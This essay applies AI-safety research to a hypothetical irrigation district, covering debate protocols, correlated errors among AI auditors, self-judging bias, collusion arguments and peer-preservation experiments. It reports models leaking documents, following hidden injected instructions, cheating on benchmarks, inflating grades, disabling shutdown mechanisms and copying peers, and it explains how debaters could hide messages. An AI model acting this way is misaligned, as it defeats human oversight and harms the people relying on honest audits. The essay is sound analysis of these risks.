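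In June 2025, some of the same researchers published a form of debate in which the rival doesn't have to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the corrected version. Three researchers who later joined the team had fixed an error in the main proof. The prover, which would be the monitor here, divides its case into claims. The estimator, which would be the auditor, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then chooses a claim whose estimate it considers wrong, says whether it's too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. A person judges the last claim. The prover gains points according to the size of the errors it correctly identifies, and the estimator loses the same number.

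Suppose the monitor supports a false accusation with ten claims. One of them is false, and neither AI knows which. The auditor can state that exactly one claim is false and give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The monitor will probably challenge the estimate for a true claim, which is only 10 percentage points too low. If it divides that claim into ten to hide the flaw again, the auditor's error shrinks to about one point. The monitor gains almost nothing, because it cannot tell which estimate is badly wrong without knowing which claim is false.

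An honest monitor with a true accusation can still win. An auditor that denies the accusation must either keep underrating true claims until a person judges one, or switch to honest estimates that contradict its earlier ones. The points at stake rise every round, so the monitor gains more from exposing the auditor than it lost in earlier rounds.

This works only if the monitor's argument is stable, so that small doubts about its claims can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with ρ (rho). If each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, so a 1 per cent doubt about each step can overturn the conclusion. By contrast, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question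 is whether most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4.

An auditor can defeat an unstable argument by spreading small doubts over it, even if the argument is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their method can't distinguish such an argument from a false one of the same form. The district would have to let some real overdrawing go unpunished to protect innocent households. The monitor would need to find only one stable argument for an accusation, but nobody knows how often a true accusation about an aquifer has one.

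The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. That may be enough for training an AI, but it gives little protection to a household whose case the method gets wrong.

### Drawing the disputed claim by lot

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that removes this weakness. The rival can either show that the argument is too fragile or pick a claim to examine at random, with odds that depend on how much each claim matters to the conclusion.

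Suppose the farmers agree to uphold an accusation if the water falls in most of 90 observation wells whenever the household's pump runs. The monitor claims it falls in 60 of them. If the accusation is false, the water falls in at most 45, so at least 15 of the monitor's 60 readings must be wrong. The auditor picks one of those 60 wells at random and a farmer measures it, which has at least a one in four chance of exposing the false accusation. Ten such checks raise the chance to at least 94 per cent.

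If the monitor claims that the water falls in only 46 wells, a single wrong reading would change the outcome, and the farmers would have to measure all 46 to be sure. The auditor can show this from the structure of the argument, and the monitor then loses the debate.

A claim may need to be divided again before a farmer can check it, and each further level multiplies the work by up to ρ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so the district would need about 190 debates for a 95 per cent chance. Checking everything would take far more work, because if each claim divided into 90, there would be 729,000 final claims.

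Li and colleagues prove that this protection holds for every question, which is what an accused household needs. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator needs a strategy suited to the prover it faces. Li and colleagues also prove that no other method that treats human judgement as a black box can handle such arguments with substantially fewer human judgements.

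The auditor's job is also much easier than in earlier debates, because it only has to know how the conclusion depends on the readings, not which readings are wrong. An ordinary program could therefore do the job in simple cases, and the district might not need a second superintelligence to check the first. But the farmers must be able to see that the readings would settle the question if they were true. Some of a superintelligence's best arguments may rest on connections that no farmer can follow, and this method gives the farmers no way to accept those arguments.

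### Judges who make mistakes

All these proofs assume that the human judge answers the final question correctly. That is reasonable when a farmer only has to lower a tape measure into a well, but not when honest judges could disagree, as they might over the onions and the potatoes.

Farmers also sometimes misread tape measures. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse how a fallible person checks the claims of a single AI. Each extra check makes the person more likely to reject a false claim, but also more likely to wrongly reject a true one. The table applies this to the 60 wells, assuming that farmers get 2 per cent of checks wrong and reject the accusation as soon as one check fails.

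| Wells checked | False accusations upheld | True accusations rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 22% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 33% |

Measuring a well again after a failed check would prevent most wrongful rejections. Zhang and colleagues also show that several small checks can be more reliable than one large check that takes the same total effort, if each small check is sufficiently easier.

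Rhetorical devices may also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one of 68 written debates about detective stories, in which two AIs accused different suspects and only one suspect was the culprit. In 64 of the debates, one side added needless jargon, argued at greater length, reasoned fallaciously or relied on information the judge had read early on. The side accusing the culprit used these devices in half of these debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used them in the other half. The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The sample was too small to establish the effect of any one device.

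The experiment may overstate the danger in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to expose the trick. But a superintelligence would probably find more effective tricks than these four.

### True evidence that misleads

A debater can also mislead people while telling the truth and winning only the cases it should win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine an AI that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. Several sets of facts would prove it, and the AI picks a set that suggests neglected maintenance is the cause, which nobody has asked about. Similarly, the district's monitor could prove a hundred genuine thefts and choose evidence involving old meters every time, until the households decided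 to buy new meters from the monitor's supplier.

Barnes and Christiano had already seen debaters combine true claims into a misleading argument for a false answer. They responded by letting the opponent challenge whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer. This doesn't help when a debater argues for the right answer but includes a hint about another subject, because objecting to the hint doesn't help the opponent win the case.

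Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version of debate in which a debater reports a probability in every round. Honest estimates vary a little, so the rules tolerate small errors. The debater can shift each report slightly in one direction to convey a hidden message and still win. The amount it conveys grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift. A debater that halves its shift to be safer can convey the same amount over four times as many rounds.

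Their remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over the last several rounds. As with the repeat readings at Gujarat's factories, averaging makes a steady bias easier to detect. Averaging over 100 rounds reveals a bias one-tenth the size of the smallest that a check on one round would reveal. In their analysis, an unbiased debater with a true case still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while one with a steady bias above the threshold wins less than 1 per cent of the time. The judge has more work because there are more rounds to check.

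This remedy addresses only a steady bias in reported probabilities. The farmers would have no such number for how strongly a piece of evidence suggests they need new meters. Picking claims at random may help somewhat, because the monitor then can't choose which well the farmers visit. But it still chooses how to divide its case and could mention the old meters in every part.

### Experiments with weaker judges

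Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, recount that in experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges who couldn't see a text that the debaters had read. It helped less when the judge could see everything, so some of the early benefit may have come from the debaters quoting the text.

In their own experiment, published in May 2026, the judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer. One AI model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also judged solutions with only the first model's argument and no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check.

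The table shows how much the judge's score changed when there was a critic, on a 100-point scale that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
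| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the one for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objection. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation for the difference as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

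Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This suggests that the district could save time by hearing the accusation and one objection, then inspecting the well. But no model had to defend an answer it had rejected, so the experiment tested only whether debate catches honest mistakes. Further questioning might be more valuable if the monitor is deceptive.

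These judges were also only moderately weaker than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what happens as that gap grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points out of eleven. The researchers rated models on general ability and on how well they played each side of four games, either as the overseer or as the system trying to evade oversight. They then calculated how often a trusted model could keep control of a system whose general rating was 400 points higher.

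| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success with a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group identify its secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The success rate falls further as the system becomes stronger. Debate has by far the highest success rate, at about half, but a judge who picked between two answers by coin toss would also be right half the time.

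In the calculation, the overseer can work through a chain of intermediate models. Each model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next only if it passes. Smaller gaps between models make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If there are five checks and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all five succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

In the main debate test, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at misleading a judge, presumably because each debater faced an opponent that could answer it. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests that a good judge could cope with very persuasive debaters. But the district's farmers won't become better judges when a supplier releases a new model. They could let a trusted AI judge for them, but they would have to hold that AI accountable too.

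The estimates come from models that are now well behind the best ones, and a superintelligence might be far more than 400 points above any judge the households could trust. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters were really competing, but two AIs that were secretly cooperating could agree beforehand which of them would lose and still stage a convincing argument.

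## AI auditors that make the same mistakes

Two AIs can overlook the same fault even when they really are competing, and then neither will raise it. Extra auditors help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose the irrigation district has five AI auditors review the monitor's decisions, and a person investigates whenever any of them objects. Each auditor misses 10 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, meaning that one auditor's miss doesn't make another's more likely, the probability that all five miss a given fault is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

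Now suppose that for half the faults, the auditors act like copies of one another, so they either all catch the fault or all miss it. They all miss 10 per cent of that half, or 5 per cent of the total, and the other half adds almost nothing. The district would overlook one fault in 20, about 5,000 times as many as before.

| Auditors | All miss the fault, if independent | All miss the fault, if half the time they fail or succeed together |
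| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0005% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | Just over 5% |

In the last column, the second auditor provides nearly all the benefit. The district couldn't detect the problem from the auditors' individual records, because each auditor misses 10 per cent of faults whether or not they miss the same ones. It has to compare which faults they missed.

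### Measuring how alike two models are

Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because two good models will often agree just by both being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a measure called CAPA. Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of a set of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both pick the right answer 49 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 3 per cent of the time, so they would agree on 52 per cent of the questions. If they agree on 76 per cent instead, they are halfway from 52 to 100, so their CAPA is 0.5. Independent models score 0 and models that always agree score 1. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

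Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The comparison used only multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for longer work such as an audit report.

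In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public set of questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. After allowing for the models' accuracy, having the same developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. Accuracy had a larger effect on the first set, where an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added 5 or 6 points. A district that hires the auditors with the best test scores will therefore tend to hire ones that make the same mistakes.

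Similarity also makes auditors lenient. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the small model was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, getting 41 per cent right to Llama's 51 per cent.

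The likely reason is that a judge without an answer key compares each answer with its own belief, so it accepts any mistake it would have made. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same developer. They underrated stronger models because they marked down right answers to questions they had got wrong. The district's auditors may well be weaker than its monitor, in which case some of their objections will come from their own errors.

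### How many auditors a panel is worth

The models in both of those studies are now old, but measurements from 2026 are no more reassuring. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

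Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics to convert such results into an equivalent number of independent judges. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they are always wrong together, the panel is equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent judges. The nine models had a correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 9/4.1, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The five auditors who fail or succeed together half the time have a correlation of 0.5, so they are equivalent to about 1.7.

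Some of Kohli's sentences were ambiguous, so the majority of the 100 people may not always have been right. But on a separate task with definite answers, the AI panel was worth about the same, 2.0 independent judges. Kohli also estimates that ten people judging the sentences would be worth between 4 and 6 independent judges, so human panels may be roughly twice as independent as AI panels.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models by asking them which of two responses was better. The table gives the results on 400 pairs with known answers.

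| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six large models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six large and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

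The three most accurate judges came from three different companies but were the least independent. On average, large models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's three models did with one another. Large and small models had few errors in common, so mixing them gave the most independent evidence. But a vote of all 11 judges was less accurate than a vote of the best three, because the small models were often wrong and their votes counted equally.

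Shared errors may be worse in forecasting, which the district depends on in a drought. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. By Kohli's formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

A vote can also overrule a correct objection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, including many that the vote got wrong. This is a good reason for the district to investigate a lone objection even when the other auditors disagree with it. But doing so leads to more false alarms. If five independent auditors each object to 5 per cent of sound decisions, people will have to investigate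 about 23 per cent of those decisions.

### When a model checks its own work

The easiest auditor to set up is the monitor itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions, such as writing code or sending an email, both in a fresh conversation and right after taking the action themselves. Models generally rated an action as safer and more correct when they had just taken it. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve code they had written after following a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

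This leniency makes it harder to tell good work from bad. On programming problems with known results, models rated a working solution above a faulty one 99 per cent of the time in a fresh conversation, but 89 per cent of the time when they wrote and rated the solution in a single reply.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and more reasoning didn't reliably help. In most tests, the bias was much weaker when a model rated another model's work. A supplier that tests its AI's self-checking on standard examples that the AI didn't write would therefore overestimate how well the AI checks its own work on the canal.

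These experiments were simple and the models are no longer current, but the remedy is easy. The district can give each decision to a new copy of the AI to review, one that has no record of having made it. This should remove most of the extra leniency, though the copy will still have the same gaps in its knowledge as the monitor. Khullar and colleagues think it very unlikely that these models were scheming, so an AI can judge its own decisions too leniently without intending to deceive.

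### Auditors who hear the monitor's explanation

An auditor from another company doesn't have this problem, but it can still be influenced by the AI it audits. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog post from May 2026, describes an experiment with 150 borderline cases about purchases, access to systems, and the release of AI models. In each case, one AI made a decision with some supporting evidence, but not enough to satisfy the relevant policy. A second AI audited the decision and gave a private verdict. In most cases, the first AI could then respond before the auditor gave its final verdict.

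In one case, an AI model had met its overall target for release but performed badly for a group of small businesses. The auditor noticed that nobody had dealt with this weakness as the policy required. The first AI conceded this but argued that it was reasonable to approve the model with a caveat and test the weakness later. When auditors gave in to such arguments, they accepted an approval that mentioned the missing evidence only as a caveat.

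None of the 25 auditors that heard no response wrongly approved a decision. Among those that heard one, 12 per cent dropped a correct objection although they had received no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent and not to be swayed by confident or polished explanations reduced this to 4 per cent. The numbers are small, and if the true rate without a response were also 12 per cent, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 25 cases.

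Strange Loop Canon suggests that an objection should stand until the audited party supplies evidence that answers it, or the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. The post acknowledges that this may be too strict, since a good argument can change how the same facts are interpreted. In the district, the monitor may also have a sound reason, which the auditor hasn't considered, for closing a gate. The auditors could record a verdict before hearing from the monitor and another afterwards. The farmers at the weekly hearing could then start with the cases in which an auditor changed its verdict without new evidence.

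### A reliable auditor or a different one

AI models also differ greatly in how often they cheat instead of doing the work. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI safety, launched a public comparison of models that includes a test of how often they exploit a loophole to get a good score without completing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. If the models cheated at the same rates when auditing, and every file gave them a chance to cheat, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on 8 files in 1,000 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 628.

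The ranking depends on the test, so the district would need to test auditors on work like its own. Gray Swan also hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read, as a monitor could do in the records its auditor reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, following the hidden instructions within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did so 94.3 per cent of the time. In another benchmark of cheating, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 was the most honest model but still had a cheating rate of 11 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

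Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for AI companies, but says it funds its public evaluations itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy.

Choosing the most reliable auditors can conflict with choosing different ones. Suppose the district has an auditor that misses 10 per cent of faults and wants to add another. One candidate also misses 10 per cent, but its result is tied to the first auditor's in half of cases and independent in the rest, so the two together would miss 5.5 per cent of faults. A second candidate misses 30 per cent, but independently, so the two together would miss only 3 per cent. The less accurate candidate is the better choice, as long as a person investigates every objection and it doesn't raise too many false alarms. Independence isn't enough, since an auditor that approves everything without checking is also independent of the first but catches no additional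 faults.

### What the remedies would have to show

There is only weak evidence that hiring auditors from different developers solves this problem. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven model families, the panel was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, slightly fewer than the full panel of nine had been. Using several developers would still help against a fault found only in one company's models. The auditors would have to show that they miss different faults before the district could rely on this approach more generally.

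Different training data might do more to keep auditors from making the same mistakes. The district could commission an auditor trained on satellite images and well records instead of the gate readings the monitor uses. To be worth the expense, it would have to catch faults from past seasons that the other auditors missed. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point is not enough. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in this way, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

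Auditors could also use different methods. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that identifies approvals in which a panel's judges may have made the same mistake, and has those approvals checked against sources. The district could similarly measure the water at the head and tail of the canal. A gauge can jam, but not for the reasons an AI might misjudge the soil. The two methods would also need different data, since a faulty meter could cause errors in both.

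In blind review, auditors see neither the monitor's explanation nor one another's verdicts. This prevents them from influencing one another during the audit but can't remove errors they already share. Kohli's nine judges made the same mistakes even though they answered separately. The district could test whether blind review helps by using it on a random half of the cases with known faults and comparing how many faults the auditors catch in each half.

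A fairly small test can expose heavily shared errors. If the district plants 100 faults, five auditors that fail or succeed together half the time will all miss the same five or so, and there is less than a 1 per cent chance that every fault will be caught by at least one of them. If the five auditors are independent, every fault will almost certainly be caught by at least one.

The district should also look at each kind of fault separately, because an average can hide a group of auditors that fail together. Hossain and colleagues simulated such a group by reversing the correct answers on selected items. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority decisions became less reliable.

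Like the staged thefts, these tests cover only faults that somebody has thought of. If none of the five auditors understands that pumping from a certain layer of rock drains the canal, they will all approve the monitor's figures. The farmers might not learn of the error until the canal runs low in a week when the AI had forecast plenty of water.

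## AI auditors that side with the monitor

An auditor might also notice that the monitor's figures are wrong and approve them anyway. This is collusion if the auditor is cooperating with the monitor or with other auditors against the households they all report to. A panel of five auditors is no better than one if all five collude, so the irrigation district needs at least one that would expose the others.

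### Setting AIs to catch one another

The physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin thinks rivalry among AIs is the only method with a chance of working. In his 2023 WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that people will soon be too slow to follow what AIs do, so only other AIs will be able to catch the ones that lie or cheat. In his view, powerful people behaved better once societies set them against one another in markets, elections, courts and science, where each had a reason to expose the others' cheating. The same method could keep working as AIs improve, because the watchers would improve too.

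An AI that can copy itself freely has little to fear from an accusation. Brin therefore wants AIs to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered name. Each would keep a small part of itself, which he calls a "Soul Kernel", in one piece of hardware, though the rest could run anywhere. Anyone could query the kernel to check an AI's identity, and refuse to deal with an AI that had none. An AI that lost its kernel in a court case would have to find another trusted host or return in a new version that convinced others it had improved. AIs that exposed a rival's misconduct would earn rewards such as memory, processing power or physical resources.

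These rewards could undermine the equality that Brin wants. If each successful report earned an AI 10 per cent more computing power, an AI with ten more successes than its rivals would have 2.6 times their computing power, so they would find it harder to catch. The district could offer a longer contract instead, if the AI or its supplier wanted one.

Brin declines to say how the courts for AIs would work and admits he doesn't know whether the idea will succeed. The missing courts matter to the households because rivals can hold one another to account without answering to anyone else. Two companies that share a canal may watch each other's water use closely while both overcharge the farmers. In Valencia, the syndics judged complaints about one another's guards, but the farmers elected the syndics.

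### Superintelligences in separate boxes

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes that superintelligences check one another, with no people involved, to establish which are safe to release. Their builders keep several very different ones in isolated "boxes", where each can ask to modify itself and can submit a proof that it is "aligned", meaning roughly that it wants what people want it to want. The others judge each proof without seeing one another's verdicts. An AI gains reputation for correct verdicts and loses it for wrong ones. It can leave its box only if its reputation is high and several other high-reputation AIs accept its proof. An AI that finds a hidden message in another's submission earns a very large reward, and the sender is destroyed.

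Negozio compares the method to a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks which tyre it was. Students telling the truth will agree, while liars have to guess. Similarly, the protocol looks for the largest group of AIs that usually agree with one another and treats that group's majority view as the truth, so no person decides which verdicts are correct.

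Suppose ten AIs judge 200 submissions, and each honest AI is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time. Two honest AIs agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, of cases. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time. If the protocol requires every pair in the group to agree at least 66 per cent of the time, it has at least a 98.9 per cent chance of picking out all the honest AIs and no others.

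The argument depends mainly on the assumption about dishonest pairs, which I don't think is safe. A dishonest AI could judge 99 cases in 100 as an honest one would and lie only in the one it cared about. It would then agree with the honest AIs about 81 per cent of the time and easily qualify for the group.

Dishonest AIs could also agree without exchanging a message. All of them presumably want to leave their boxes, and each could think of the policy "accept every proof" on its own. If all ten followed it, they would always agree, gain reputation for agreeing and release one another. A lie that benefits all of them stands out from other lies, so they could converge on it. This weakens Negozio's argument that separated AIs can converge only on the truth because there are countless possible lies.

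If six of the ten AIs told the same lies, the protocol would identify them as the honest group. In refereed delegation, a single honest party can defeat nine liars. Negozio does suggest running several groups and having each group's candidate for release examine the history of the others. That could stop a bad release, but only if at least one of the candidates is aligned.

Negozio leaves open how to build such different superintelligences or a secure box, and concedes that using more boxes raises the risk of escape. If each of ten boxes has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10 per cent. The households also could not hold these AIs to account, because the protocol forbids all communication between the AIs and people.

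### The case for expecting collusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect that AIs smart enough to matter will collude. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine a few children who officially govern a city of sociopaths. The children use a chest of treasure to reward any sociopath who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

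The argument rests on four premises: the AIs want things that people would not give them; they would gain more by dividing up what people control than by collecting rewards; they can trust one another to keep to a deal; and people can't offer them a better one.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the last two premises. They argue that AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a new AI that represents them both. People could not take part in such deals, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. The AIs might also respect one another's property while taking people's, just as a farmer's neighbours don't think him a thief for taking eggs from his hens. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these predictions are uncertain, and think it hard to say whether several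 AIs of comparable ability will exist.

The first premise may not hold for some auditors. If even one of them wants to serve the households, the others have to deceive it or keep it out. But conflicting aims would not be enough to protect the households, because two AIs that each want the whole canal might still prefer half of it to being switched off.

The second premise depends on the plot's odds of success. Suppose an auditor earns 10 by informing, but if it joins the plot, it gains 100 if the plot succeeds and loses 50 if it fails. Joining is better on average only if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. If the plot fails whenever anybody talks, and each member independently keeps quiet 90 per cent of the time, a plot that needs the silence of five others has a 59 per cent chance of success. With nine others, the chance falls to 39 per cent, and informing becomes slightly better.

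That result depends on the third premise. If the AIs could verify one another's intentions, so that each could be relied on to keep quiet 99.9 per cent of the time, nine others would all keep quiet about 99 per cent of the time. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could do this. If it could prove its trustworthiness to other AIs, a small program might be able to check the proof too, as Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs. People could then demand the same proof, though they would still need to understand exactly what it proved.

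The engineer Eric Drexler thinks designers can prevent this trust from developing. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder. The last column of the table applies them to the district.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | What the district could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few AIs | Many AIs | Use a large pool of auditors |
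| The plot survives if some refuse to join | One refusal ruins it | Investigate whenever any auditor objects |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposing aims | Buy from several developers and pay auditors to find faults |
| Free communication | Narrow, controlled channels | Pass all files through a district office |
| Repeated decisions that the others can see | Single decisions with little visibility | Give each case to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier ones |
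| All the AIs know how things stand | They lack this shared knowledge | Keep the membership of each panel secret |

Drexler notes that engineers have ordinary reasons to choose most of the conditions in the middle column. Varied critics, for example, tend to produce better answers. He therefore rejects the claim that advanced AIs will inevitably collude. His argument is mainly about systems that answer questions, so it fits the auditors better than the monitor, which runs the same canal week after week where everyone can see it.

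The households also want a lot of information made public, which can help colluders. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) notes that open data makes corruption harder but lets price-fixing companies check on one another. The European Commission once made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they were considering. Similarly, the district could publish gate closures immediately but keep each auditor's verdicts secret until the end of the season.

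Drexler's conditions make collusion less likely if the AIs have to learn about one another by talking or watching. The conditions help less if a superintelligence can predict what the others will do just by thinking about their situation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to find some way to coordinate, and no experiment on current models can settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

### Models that protected another model

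Experiments can show whether current models report honestly on one another. Potter, Crispino and colleagues tested eight models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026), including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which are now well behind the best. All eight sometimes protected another AI from shutdown without being asked to.

In one type of task, a model had to grade another AI's work, and the other AI would be shut down if it failed. The researchers made sure the work deserved to fail. The model also found a record of how well the two AIs had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Some models inflated the grade or switched off the shutdown mechanism. Others graded honestly only when they thought people were monitoring them. In separate tasks that involved moving or deleting files, some models saved an unauthorized copy of the other AI.

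Models protected even uncooperative peers, but did so more often when the peer had been cooperative, and the highest rate was 99 per cent. Dawn Song, who led the research, explained in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting anybody. A second Fortune report (2026) includes the researchers' warning that AI agents could become reluctant to flag failures or recommend a shutdown, both of which the district would need its auditors to do.

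*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, found the same pattern in most tasks. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some of those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter's team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. The replication also varied several features of the experiment.

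| What changed | Effect on protection |
| --- | --- |
| The peer was a human employee who would be fired | No significant difference, in four models |
| Model size, within the Qwen3.5 family | Larger models generally protected peers less, but not at every step |
| Amount of reasoning | More reasoning increased it in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 |
| Stage of training, in the small model OLMo-3-7B | Total misconduct hardly changed, but saving copies became rarer and honesty only under monitoring became more common |

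The result for human employees is the most informative. If models protect people about as much as they protect AIs, they are probably not acting out of loyalty to other AIs. They may dislike causing a colleague's dismissal. Some Claude models openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal would harm the households much less than a false grade, because the households would know to ask another auditor.

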